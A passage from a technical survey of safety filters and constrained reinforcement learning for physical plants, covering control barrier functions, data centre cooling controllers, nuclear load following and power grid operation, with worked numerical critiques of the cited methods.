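The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. At each moment, the filter selects the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy this condition. If the model is exact, a plant that starts in a safe state remains safe indefinitely.

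*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version for controllers that act in steps, in which the margin may shrink by at most a fraction s per step. In the example, the margin is 0.6 °C. With s = 1, the controller can use the whole margin in one step, so the filter corrects the action to 1.2, as before. With s = 0.5, the next margin must be at least 0.3 °C, which limits the action to 0.6. With s = 0.25, the limit is 0.3. A small s makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, but it also overrides more proposals that would have been harmless.

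*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the action must directly affect a barrier function's rate of change. The margin h, defined as 27 °C minus the air temperature, does not meet this requirement if the chilled-water valve first changes the water temperature, which only later changes the air temperature. Every valve position then gives the same rate of warming at the moment of decision, so the filter cannot use that rate to distinguish safe positions from unsafe ones.

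One remedy is to define the margin by where the air is heading. If colder water takes five minutes to arrive, a designer might use

h = 27 − T − 5r,

where r is the present rate of warming in °C per minute. At 26.5 °C and 0.2 °C a minute, h is already −0.5, although the air is still half a degree below its limit. This simple version assumes that the rate will not increase during the five minutes. There are general methods for such delayed effects, known as high-order barrier functions.

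Disturbances weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the plant stays inside a set somewhat larger than the intended one. For example, if α(h) = 0.2h per minute and unmodelled heat warms the air by up to 0.05 °C a minute, the temperature can settle as much as 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 °C above the limit. An operator who knows the maximum disturbance can compensate by lowering the filter's limit by 0.25 °C.

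### Checking for an escape route

Finding a valid barrier function for a large plant is difficult. A predictive safety filter avoids part of the work by searching for a safe way out at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe the procedure:

1. Look for a plan of N steps that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, respects every limit, and ends in a set of states where a simple, known controller can keep the plant safe.
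2. If there is such a plan, carry out its first action.
3. If there is none, use the remainder of the last successful plan, replanning over the steps that are left.
4. If that plan runs out, switch to the simple controller.

In a data hall, the simple controller might run every air handler at full cooling. Suppose the proposed action lets the air warm by 0.2 °C a minute, the filter checks once a minute, and colder water takes five minutes to arrive. If the filter accepts the action and calls for full cooling a minute later, the air warms for six minutes, or by 1.2 °C. To keep the air within a 27 °C limit, the filter can therefore accept the action only if the air is at 25.8 °C or below. If the filter considered only the next minute, it would accept the action at up to 26.8 °C.

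When the model is uncertain, the filter plans within limits that get tighter the further ahead it plans. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, the limits are 2% tighter one step ahead and about 38% tighter 20 steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with a chosen probability, the plant always respects all its limits. The proof assumes that a first plan exists, that the terminal set is correct, and that, with the same probability, the model error always stays within a small enough bound. The theorem shows only that such a bound exists, so the designers chose the amount of tightening by simulation.

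The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. The learner with the filter succeeded after eight episodes with no violations, while the same learner without it broke the limits.

### When no correction exists

The old plan in step 3 is useful only if the plant is close to the state the model predicted. A failed fan or an unexpected load can push the plant into a state from which no plan satisfies the limits, so the filter can't supply a safe correction when one is most needed.

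*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) lets the filter accept the smallest violation it can find. Suppose the air has jumped to 27.6 °C and cannot return below 27 °C within one step. The filter first finds the plan with the least total excess over the limits. It then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the total within that excess. Equipment limits, such as maximum fan speed, remain fixed.

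Minimising how far the plant exceeds its limits does not guarantee that it becomes safe again. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits along the plan and put a barrier function on its last state. They prove that the plant returns towards the safe set if no further disturbance occurs. They tested the method on two numerical examples, one of them a vehicle. The method shortens a violation but can't undo one that has already begun, so the hall still needs an interlock.

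### Correction with a heat balance

*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies action correction to a single data hall, simulated in the building-energy program EnergyPlus. The controller, Safari, chooses the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes. The air in the hot zone behind the servers must not exceed 32 °C.

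A linear model is inaccurate here, as in the earlier pump example, because halving the flow doubles the warming. Once the hall has settled,

T = T_in + kQ/f,

where T_in is the supply temperature, Q is the heat load, f is the flow, and k is a constant.

Safari first trains a neural network to copy a conventional controller from its records, and estimates k from the same records. Because k is the only constant to fit, records of safe operation are enough to predict unsafe temperatures too. A general-purpose neural network trained on those records predicted unsafe states badly. It became accurate only with data from random actions, and collecting that data would have overheated a real hall.

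With imitation alone, the policy went three days without a violation. It then started to break the limit as it explored, so the team added the correction. They compared several methods over 50 simulated days of learning, with the same load pattern each day. The counts below are approximate because most are derived from published ratios. Three-quarters of violations exceeded the limit by no more than the amount in the last column.

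| Method | Violations in 50 days | Upper-quartile excess |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 500 | 14.5 °C |
| Full cooling after each violation | 360 | 7.6 °C |
| Correction with a linear model | 500 | 2.3 °C |
| Correction with the settled heat balance | 450 | 1.5 °C |
| Correction with the changing heat balance (Safari-2) | 5 | 0.8 °C |

Compared with the penalty, the linear correction, which is based on Dalal and colleagues' method, made violations smaller but no less frequent. Safari-2 did much better because it tracks the temperature as it changes during the 15 minutes instead of assuming the hall has settled.

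Five violations in 4,800 steps are still far too many for a hard limit. At that rate, the hall would exceed 32 °C about 36 times a year. This may be partly because Safari-2 compares the limit with the average predicted temperature over the period. If the air warms steadily from 30 °C to 33 °C, the average is 31.5 °C, so Safari-2 allows the action.

A second test used the recorded load of 4,000 real servers, which changed every minute. To guard against these changes, Safari-3 also assumes that the load will rise as steeply as it ever did from the same starting level in past records.

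| Controller | Total power | Violations | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyPlus's built-in controller | 110.7 kW | not reported | not reported |
| Penalty in the reward | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.46 °C |
| Safari-2 | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.65 °C |
| Safari-3 | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.34 °C |

Safari-3 had 99% fewer violations than the penalty method but used 3.4% more power. It used 25.7% less power than the built-in controller, but that controller only holds a temperature. Much of the saving probably came from the servers. In the team's tests of the uncorrected learner, server power fell by more than 20% because colder supply air let the servers' own fans slow down. The saving therefore depends on how well the simulator models those fans.

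Wang and colleagues consider it difficult to guarantee no violations, because the load is random. They suggest, but did not test, adding a duct to send cold air from a standby cooling unit straight to the hot zone when a sensor reading, taken every second, approaches the limit.

### Halls that go from idle to full power in seconds

Wang and colleagues' servers ran many unrelated jobs, whose changes in power use partly cancel out. When thousands of processors train one AI model, they start and stop together. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) describes racks that jump from 20% to 100% of full power almost instantly when a job starts, which also affects the grid supplying the hall. The experienced plant operator who wrote the post found that the hall had enough cooling capacity but could not deliver it quickly enough.

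Water cools these racks directly. When 2 kg of water a second flows through a rack, the water warms by about 2.4 °C if the rack uses 20 kilowatts and about 12 °C if it uses 100 kilowatts. A PID controller that measures the coolant temperature reacts only after that heat has reached its sensor. Phaidra (2026) puts the resulting delay at three to five minutes. The processors may then slow themselves down to avoid damage, and operators often keep the water colder than necessary as a precaution.

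Phaidra sells a learning controller for this problem. Its chief executive, Jim Gao, previously led DeepMind's work on cooling Google's data centres. The controller monitors the racks' power draw, which rises before the coolant warms, and adjusts the setpoints of the coolant distribution units. The company says this cuts the response delay to under 10 seconds and makes temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller than with well-tuned PID control. It reports tests on live systems, including an NVIDIA cluster that was training language models and equipment run by the cloud company CoreWeave.

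This is a company's claim about its own product, and Phaidra published the supporting white paper jointly with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and the data centre operator Applied Digital. Phaidra's figures also vary, possibly because the tests differed. The January post reports that overshoots fell from 3–5 °C to less than 0.5 °C, while the product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, reports a fall from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C. None of the three accounts gives the number of load steps tested, the worst overshoot or the number of times a temperature passed a hard limit.

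Smaller overshoots make a violation less likely only if the operator keeps the old margin, but Phaidra promotes warmer water, which reduces that margin, as a benefit. Suppose a hall holds its coolant 6 °C below the limit because overshoots reach 6 °C. If overshoots fall to 1 °C, the operator might raise the setpoint by 4 °C. If the power signal then fails and PID control takes over just as a job starts, the overshoot could return to 6 °C and take the coolant 4 °C above the limit. To prevent this, the software would need to lower the setpoint as soon as it lost the signal, and even then the water might not cool in time.

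### Fast steps and a model fitted to slower data

Sudden jumps in load are a problem for any correction model that assumes the load stays nearly constant until the next decision. Suppose the engineers fitted the model T′ = 26.4 + 0.5a to records in which the load never changed by more than 5 percentage points per step, and these changes moved the air temperature by at most 0.1 °C. A jump from 20% to 100% is 16 times as large as a 5-point change. If its effect is also 16 times as large, it adds 1.6 °C.

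The corrected action of 1.2 would then bring the air to 28.6 °C instead of 27 °C. Even with no change to the setpoint, the air would reach 28 °C. The controller would have had to lower the setpoint by 2 °C before the jump, and if it can change the setpoint by only 1 °C per step, no correction exists. To withstand an unexpected jump like this, the hall would have to keep its air at 25.4 °C or below whenever a job might start, which takes extra energy every day.

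The problem may also not show in the records. Five-minute averages turn one minute at full power and four minutes at 20% into a steady 36%. When load changes slowly, the existing controller increases cooling to match, so the temperature hardly moves. A model fitted to those records may learn that load has little effect on temperature, for the same reason that Google's routine records contained little information about its valves. When load jumps suddenly, the heat arrives before the extra cooling, and its full effect appears for the first time.

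Safari-3's worst-case ramp would help only against load steps that appear in the records. Wang and colleagues built it from four days of data from an ordinary internet data centre. The first large training job in a new hall could raise the load more steeply than anything in such records. Rack power gives the controller an earlier signal, and advance notice from the job scheduler would give it even more time. Either way, engineers need to test the correction model with deliberate load steps, starting with small ones while the coolant is well below its limit.

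### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulator that is regularly updated with measurements from one plant. It can test a proposed action before the real hall carries it out, as a shield for a power grid does with a switching action. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for data centres in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*. They train many policies in the twin and keep the best ones. In operation, the twin takes in the latest sensor readings and simulates the action each policy suggests. The software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, then selects the best candidate, which an engineer can review before it reaches the plant.

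A digital twin of a real data centre, built in EnergyPlus and calibrated with the centre's records, had average errors ranging from 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.9% for pump power. The best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules. Throughout the evaluation, it kept the air entering the servers between 18 °C and 27 °C and the humidity within its limits.

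But these results come from the twin, not the real hall. Training and testing used the same simulator, so the test could not expose the simulator's errors. The published calibration errors also don't cover the temperature of the air entering the servers, to which the 27 °C limit applies. The closest quantity listed is the average temperature of the air returning to the cooling units, with an error of 0.97%, or about 0.3 °C at 30 °C. Even an accurate average doesn't rule out a hot rack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs wider testing in real data centres.

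Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, provide a public benchmark based on a twin of the liquid cooling at Frontier, the supercomputer whose pumps Jadhav and Liu studied. A learned controller sets the temperature and flow of the coolant, divides it among groups of servers with valves, and manages the cooling towers. The main measure of thermal performance is the share of time that the server groups spend between 20 °C and 40 °C:

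| Controller | Time within range | Average cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 76.9% | 237 kW |
| Learned coolant control without valves, conventional towers | 64.9% | 218 kW |
| Best learned controller | 95.6% | 207 kW |

The best controller still spent 4.4% of the time outside the range, or about an hour a day, though some of that may have been harmless time below 20 °C. In larger simulated systems that it had not trained on, it stayed within range 86% to 96% of the time. The reward favours low temperatures but does not enforce a limit, and the team leaves users to develop hard safety checks in the benchmark before any live test.

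Naug and colleagues say the twin has been checked against Frontier's actual cooling system, but that check may not cover the valves for individual server groups, which they added themselves. The benchmark also lacks a model of heat inside the chips, and the team has not yet evaluated it on a range of AI workloads, which would include the sudden changes in load that make these halls difficult to cool.

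None of the team's learned controllers has run real equipment. It plans to start with a small physical cooling system, then run a controller in shadow mode at a working data centre. The controller would then take supervised control of a non-critical part of the cooling. Phaidra also trained its controllers in digital twins first, but has already moved them to live halls, where they continue to learn.

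## Following electricity demand with a nuclear plant

Operators have traditionally run nuclear plants at constant power. Owners now have reason to vary output with demand, which engineers call load following, because there is more wind and solar power on the grid and nuclear plants have running costs almost ten times those of a modern gas plant. Each change of power also changes temperatures inside the plant, and repeated heating and cooling can make components fail. Working entirely in simulation, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to follow demand as closely as two temperature limits allow, in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*.

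### The reactor and its temperature limits

The simulated plant is a 320-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. One loop of salt carries heat from the core to a heat exchanger, and a second loop carries it on to a steam generator. Three PID controllers hold the reactor's power and the temperatures of the salt entering and leaving the core at their setpoints. These controllers use all the available actuators, so temperatures in the second loop settle at new values whenever the power changes. Sun and colleagues set a minimum temperature for the second-loop salt entering the heat exchanger and a maximum for the salt leaving it.

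The learned controller sets only the power that the PID controllers aim for. At each step it receives the plant's temperatures and flows, the demand, and the current values of the two limits, which can change during a run. Its reward is −(p − a)², where p is the demand and a is the power it chooses. While the temperatures are far from their limits, the best choice is a = p. In one test, the demand fell in several ramps. The controller followed it for about 2,100 seconds, then held the power above demand because a temperature was about to cross its limit.

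These limits protect components from wear, while separate systems protect the reactor from accidents. Sun and colleagues place their method at the lowest safety level defined by Brunke and colleagues, where a controller is only encouraged to satisfy its constraints.

Argonne National Laboratory's detailed simulator, SAM, takes days to compute a single manoeuvre. Training therefore used a much faster model, fitted to SAM data with a method that looks for a short equation to describe how the plant changes. It took 21,600 simulated manoeuvres with random demand curves, each 2,250 steps long. If each manoeuvre took an hour on a real plant, running them all would take two and a half years of continuous ramping up and down.

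### A penalty that grows after violations

Sun and colleagues start from a limit on the probability of any violation during a manoeuvre. That probability is hard to optimise directly, so they replace it with a stricter budget on the expected number of violations, the approach justified by Markov's inequality. They also correct for discounting, which can make late violations count for too little. For each limit, they require

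E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ δ(1 − γ),

where Cₜ is 1 if the plant violates that limit at step t and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9974, a violation at the last step has a weight of about 0.0029, which is still more than the factor of 0.0026 on the right. A violation at the first step counts about 385 times as much as the bound on the probability requires, so the budget is very cautious on paper.

The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary learning problem by subtracting λCₜ from the reward. The multiplier λ is the price of one violating step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy, looks for the best policy at the current price. A slower process then adjusts the price:

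λ ← λ + η · max(0, J − d),

where J is the cost measured in the latest simulated episodes, d is the budget and η is the step size. The multiplier starts at zero, so the first policies follow demand and ignore the limits.

Suppose the best policy at multiplier λ violates a limit in 40 − 100λ steps per episode, at most one such step is allowed per episode, and η is 0.005. We ignore discounting for simplicity.

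| Update | λ before | Violating steps per episode | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 20.5 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 10.8 | 0.341 |
| 4 | 0.341 | 5.9 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 0.366 | 3.4 | 0.378 |

The penalty rises only because the policy has already gone over budget. The excess halves at each update but never reaches zero. If each update uses 36 episodes, the first five updates include about 2,900 violating steps.

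A larger step size would end the violations sooner. With η = 0.02, the first update raises λ to 0.78, and the policy then stays clear of the limit. But Sun and colleagues never let λ fall. This prevents the policy from swinging between safe and unsafe behaviour, and it would also keep this controller more cautious than necessary. The more common rule, which DeepThermal used for coal plants, lowers λ when the cost is under budget. Lowering λ here would take about 20 updates, because a policy can be at most one step under a budget of one.

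### Results in the fast model

Sun and colleagues compared their learned multiplier with five fixed ones on 30 new demand curves. The score is the tracking reward minus the number of violations. The distance is how far temperatures went past their limits, and the paper gives no unit.

| Multiplier | Score | Violation distance | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −251.8 | 0.000033 | 0.15% |
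| Fixed at 0.1 | −1,600.3 | 0.67 | 37.0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | −746.0 | 0.26 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | −261.9 | 0.000051 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | −258.4 | 0.000036 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | −273.0 | 0.000095 | 0.49% |

The learned multiplier did best on every measure, though a fixed value of 0.4 came close. Its main advantage is probably that nobody has to find 0.4 by trial and error. The choice of network mattered more than fine-tuning λ by a few tenths. A version with a memory of past states responded more slowly and spent 8.0% of the time in violation.

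The last column gives the share of time spent in violation, which does not determine the probability that a manoeuvre contains a violation. A share of 0.15% means about 100 violating steps across the 30 tests. The controller broke a limit in only one of the 30 manoeuvres if all of those steps fell in one test, but in every manoeuvre if they were spread evenly. In both cases the average is 3.4 violating steps per manoeuvre, which is too high for Markov's inequality to give any guarantee.

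Sun and colleagues also compare their controller with a reference governor, a conventional program that adjusts setpoints to respect limits. In one plotted test, the governor let a temperature fall slightly below its minimum, while the learned controller did not. They don't report how often the governor violates limits, although a plant owner would most want to compare the two controllers on that rate.

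### The same controller in the detailed simulator

For the test in SAM, the team trained a new controller at SAM's finer time resolution and limited how much it could change the power at each step. The controller followed demand well at first. When a temperature approached its limit, the controller stopped following demand and its power setting began to oscillate, which made other parts of the simulated plant unstable. Sun and colleagues report no violation rate for this test. They still interpret it as a sign that the method would work in real plants, which seems optimistic.

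The researchers suspect the fast model. Its training data came from SAM runs with smooth demand curves, without the abrupt corrections that a learned controller makes. Moving the control blades suddenly can change a reactor's power exponentially, and the fast model had no examples of this. Google's cooling records had a similar gap, with few changes that the existing controller would not have made.

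The fast model was least reliable for the unusual actions that keep the plant within its limits. This weakness matters for any method that raises a penalty after violations. Such a method needs violations to learn from, so it should be trained in a simulator, where violations do no harm. Safety on the real plant then depends on the simulator being accurate near the limits, especially for those unusual actions.

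### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to prevent violations at each update instead of penalising them afterwards. Their method, CPO, uses the advantage A(s, a), the extra future reward from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. From episodes run with the current policy πₖ, CPO chooses the next policy to

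maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D ≤ ρ.

J(πₖ) is the current policy's expected discounted cost, and D measures the average difference between the current and next policies' action probabilities. The first constraint uses a prediction of the next policy's cost, based on states that the current policy visits. This prediction becomes less reliable as the policies diverge, so ρ limits how much they can differ.

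Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2ρ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The excess does not build up from one update to the next, because each update starts again from the original budget d.

With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound provides no useful limit. Reducing the permitted excess to 0.01 would require ρ to be about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which would hardly let the policy change. Achiam and colleagues derive a stricter update that keeps every policy within budget, but they use CPO because the stricter update's steps would be too small.

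The proof also assumes exact values for the costs and advantages, which a learner has to estimate from samples. After a bad estimate, there may be no nearby policy that meets the cost limit. CPO then takes a step chosen only to reduce cost, but by then the policy has already exceeded the limit.

On simulated robots, CPO did much better than its bound, keeping the cost close to the budget through most of training. The Lagrangian method usually met the budget by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. In one task, a four-legged robot looked safe until it learned to run after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in a simpler task but reduced the reward substantially.

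Achiam and colleagues gained a further safety margin by adding a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost function. This nearly offset CPO's approximation errors. Sun and colleagues did not test CPO on the reactor, so there is no direct comparison for load following.

### Training on the chance of a violation

Although Sun and colleagues call their method chance-constrained, it trains on the expected number of violating steps. A true chance constraint treats an episode with one violating step the same as an episode with 40. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, update the multiplier with

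λ ← max(0, λ − η(S − (1 − δ))),

where S is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. In their version, λ is a reward for safety, so a higher value again makes the policy more cautious. With δ = 0.01, each safe episode lowers λ by 0.01η and each unsafe one raises it by 0.99η. The multiplier stays level when one episode in 100 is unsafe.

Updating the policy using S is difficult. On the reactor, S would be a single yes-or-no result for 2,250 decisions and would not show which decision caused a violation. The resulting estimates are right on average but vary a lot from batch to batch. Counting violating steps gives steadier estimates because each violation is recorded at the step where it occurs, but this changes the quantity being optimised.

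Chen and Paternain compromise by counting short windows of time that are completely safe. In a ten-step episode, a single violation in the middle spoils one step, or three of the eight possible three-step windows. A run of five violations in the middle spoils five steps, or seven windows. The longer the window, the less the length of a violation matters, and with one ten-step window it makes no difference. They prove that, for every window length, a suitable threshold keeps the probability of an unsafe episode at or below δ. On six simulated robot tasks, intermediate windows gave a better balance of reward and safety than either extreme.

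Both approaches have less evidence to work with as the policy improves. If one episode in 100 is unsafe, a batch of 36 contains no violations about 70% of the time. If the limit were one unsafe episode in 10,000, nearly every batch would contain no violations, whether or not the policy met the limit.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* makes better use of each sample. The method tracks how much allowance the policy has left before it breaks the limit. It then works backwards from the end of the episode to calculate the probability of breaking the limit from each state and remaining allowance, assuming the worst transition probabilities that fit the data. The same samples can therefore certify any policy in the class the method searches, without a new test for each one.

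The paper tests this on a battery connected to a simulated 14-node power grid, where the total severity of line overloads may exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. A comparison method that limits expected cost was too conservative to return any policy at 10,000 samples. The best policy under that limit would have earned only 0.2% less, so the main advantage in this example was needing less data. The method must be able to sample from every state on request, which is possible in a simulator but not on a running plant. The 15% limit is also very loose for this field.

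Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reject cost budgets for hard limits. Their method, RESPO, learns the probability φ(s) that the policy will ever violate a limit from state s. In an unsafe state φ is 1, and elsewhere it is the average of φ over the possible next states. If a ramp leads to a state with φ = 0.2 one time in ten and to a state with φ = 0 otherwise, φ is 0.02 before the ramp.

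Where a safe policy exists, RESPO maximises reward and requires a future cost of zero. Where none exists, it minimises the total violation, which in deterministic systems is also guaranteed to bring the plant back to safety if that is possible. Once trained, the method had few or no violations on simulated robots, but it too learns φ from experience that includes violations.

### Keeping to the budget while learning

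Some theory does cover the learning period. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study learners that face the same problem in K episodes of H steps, with |S| states and |A| actions. Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy known to have an expected cost c₀ below the budget τ. It proceeds as follows:

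1. Estimate costs and transition probabilities from all episodes so far.
2. Add a margin to each estimated cost, larger where there are fewer data, and a bonus to each estimated reward.
3. Run the known safe policy until its own cost, including the margin, falls below (τ + c₀)/2.
4. After that, run the policy with the highest reward, including the bonus, among those whose cost with the margin is within budget.

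*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) improves on this by also using the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, with a margin on cost designed to offset this optimism. The table gives the rates for large K, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Regret | Total excess over the budget | Prior knowledge of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimistic methods, such as OptCMDP | grows as √K | grows as √K | no safe policy |
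| OptPess-LP | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K)/(τ − c₀) | zero | a safe policy and its cost |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³√(\|S\|³\|A\|K)/(τ − c₀) | at most a constant | the cost of some safe policy |
| DOPE | H³\|S\|√(\|A\|K)/(τ − c₀) | zero | a safe policy and its cost |

OptPess-PrimalDual, Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, is for cases where someone knows that a safe policy exists but not what it is. It uses a multiplier and tightens the budget most in the early episodes. The policy can go over budget at first, but the total excess stops growing. Episodes under budget offset episodes over budget in that total, so with a budget of 1, a learner that alternates between policies with expected costs of 2 and 0 has no total excess.

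"Zero" violation means that, with high probability, every policy tried has an expected cost within budget. In one of Bura and colleagues' tests, a media-streaming device may use a fast connection for an average of five steps out of ten. A policy that uses it for eight steps in one episode and two in the next does not count as a violation. The theorems would not apply to a budget of exactly zero, because no policy could have a lower cost.

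A load-following plant has a natural safe policy, which is to hold its power constant, but the learner would have to use it for a very long time. In a small problem with ten states, three actions and 24 hourly steps a day, 10,000 visits to one action in one state at one hour would take at least 27 years. Even then, OptPess-LP's margin would be about 12 per step at 99% confidence. The real cost of a step is at most 1, so the learner would still be running the safe policy.

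Bura and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their simulations, where OptPess-LP kept using the safe policy for very long periods. DOPE stopped using it sooner and had much lower regret, and none of its policies exceeded the budget. The two problems they describe in most detail have only 3 and 21 states, and they leave problems with too many states to list in a table to future work.

### The least budget of violations

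Castellano and colleagues replace the average with a limit that must hold in every possible episode: at most Δ units of damage in total, where each harmful step causes one unit. They calculate k(s, a), the smallest remaining budget that makes action a safe in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

Suppose a fast ramp usually leaves the plant in a normal state but can also overheat it, which causes one unit of damage. From the hot state, even the best action may cause one more unit before the plant recovers. In the normal state, holding power constant never causes damage. The ramp requires a budget of max(0, 1 + 1) = 2, while holding power constant requires none. A controller with Δ = 0 therefore cannot use the ramp, however rarely it causes overheating.

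The controller also has to track how much of its damage budget is left. In Castellano and colleagues' example, one action earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. With a hard budget of Δ = 5, the best policy takes the first action exactly five times and then stops. If the limit of 5 applies only to expected damage, the best policy without memory takes the first action with probability 5/6 each time and causes more than five units of damage in about a third of episodes.

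To calculate k, a learner needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then

(1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each state and action are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 states, ten actions, δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, that is about 21,400 samples for each of the 10,000 pairs. If μ is one in a million, it is about 21 million. These samples have to come from a simulator or from trying every action on the plant, including the harmful ones. A possible transition that is missing from the simulator makes an unsafe action look certain to be safe.

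### When the plant drifts

The guarantees for learning over many episodes assume that the plant behaves the same way in each one. A real reactor changes as its fuel burns up and deposits form in its heat exchangers. Sun and colleagues' controller receives the demand and the limits as inputs, so it can respond when either changes. But the demand curves for training and testing were generated the same way, and the simulated plant never aged.

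A rough calculation shows how much drift slows learning. Suppose a learner estimates transition probabilities from the last W episodes, and the true probabilities change by a total of B over K episodes. The random error is about 1/√W, and outdated data add an error of up to about WB/K. The best window, W = (K/B)^(2/3), balances the two errors at about (B/K)^(1/3) each. If regret per episode is proportional to this error, total regret grows as B^(1/3)K^(2/3), compared with √K for a plant that does not change.

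With K = 1,000 and B = 1, the best window is 100 episodes and each error is about 0.1. With B = 8, the best window shrinks to 25 episodes and each error doubles. If the plant keeps drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to K, so the error never shrinks and regret grows in proportion to time. Violations can also grow in proportion to time unless the learner adds a margin for the drift.

The designer needs an upper bound on B in advance, like the bound on daily change at the compressor station, to set the window and the margin. The learner also needs a fallback policy that stays within budget as the plant changes, with enough slack to cover the margin. Over 24 steps, an error of 0.001 in the probability of reaching some group of states at each step can change the expected number of violating steps by up to 0.28. A learner with a budget of 0.01 and a worst-case margin for that error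 could never leave its fallback policy.

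## Operating a transmission grid with a simulator as the check

A power grid follows well-known physical equations, so its operators can calculate an action's effects before taking it. High-voltage lines bring power from generators to towns and factories, and each line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. Too much power can damage a line permanently, and protection equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. If that overloads another line, the failures can cascade into a blackout.

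A line's loading is its flow as a percentage of its limit, and the controller must keep every line at or below 100%. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Redispatch changes how much the generators produce, which usually means compensating their owners. Switching reroutes the power by disconnecting a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options grows exponentially. A substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 55 possible arrangements, and some large substations have over 65,000. No practical method finds the best arrangement for a large grid, so operators rely mostly on what has worked before.

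### Grid2Op and its competitions

France's transmission operator, RTE, developed the open-source simulator Grid2Op for "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submitted software that controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The first tests lasted one to three days. In some, no overload occurred, or the overload went away by itself. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes these tests as a check that controllers did not overreact. The grid grew from 20 lines in 2019 to 59 in 2020, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

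*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces the winning methods. The 2019 winner combined deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with imitation of good examples. Later winners used evolutionary search over a fixed set of actions (2020), tree search (2022) and PPO with expert rules (2023). The runner-up in one 2020 contest, described in *PowRL* (2022), first trained a network to imitate an expert program and then improved it with PPO. Many entrants' controllers also acted only when a line was close to its limit, and simulated the few most promising actions before choosing one.

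Zetto and colleagues compared several methods on a grid with 14 substations, where a full test lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks. Their tree search simulates sequences of actions and extends the promising ones. The basic version runs up to 250 simulations per decision.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch only | 1,670 | 20.7% |
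| PPO, switching only | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| Tuned PPO with expert rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Tree search, basic version | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| Tree search, rewarded only for survival | 7,937 | 98.4% |

The best controller needed about 40 million training steps, equivalent to 380 years of operation, so it could only have learned in a simulator.

Surviving 98.4% of the time on average is not the same as a 1.6% chance of collapse. Let L be the number of steps lost in a test. Its average was 127 and its standard deviation 515, and for any such quantity

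P(L > 0) ≥ E[L]²/E[L²] = 127²/(127² + 515²) ≈ 5.7%.

So the grid collapsed in at least about one test in 18. If that rate held over 13 independent four-week periods, the chance of a year without a collapse would be at most 46%. The tests are probably much harsher than normal operation, since a real grid would rarely collapse after three days without switching. But these results are the controllers' best during training, so they slightly overstate how well the controllers perform.

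### Simulating an action before carrying it out

A shield turns the competitors' habit of simulating actions into a rule. It works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A simulator calculates the loading of every line after that action.
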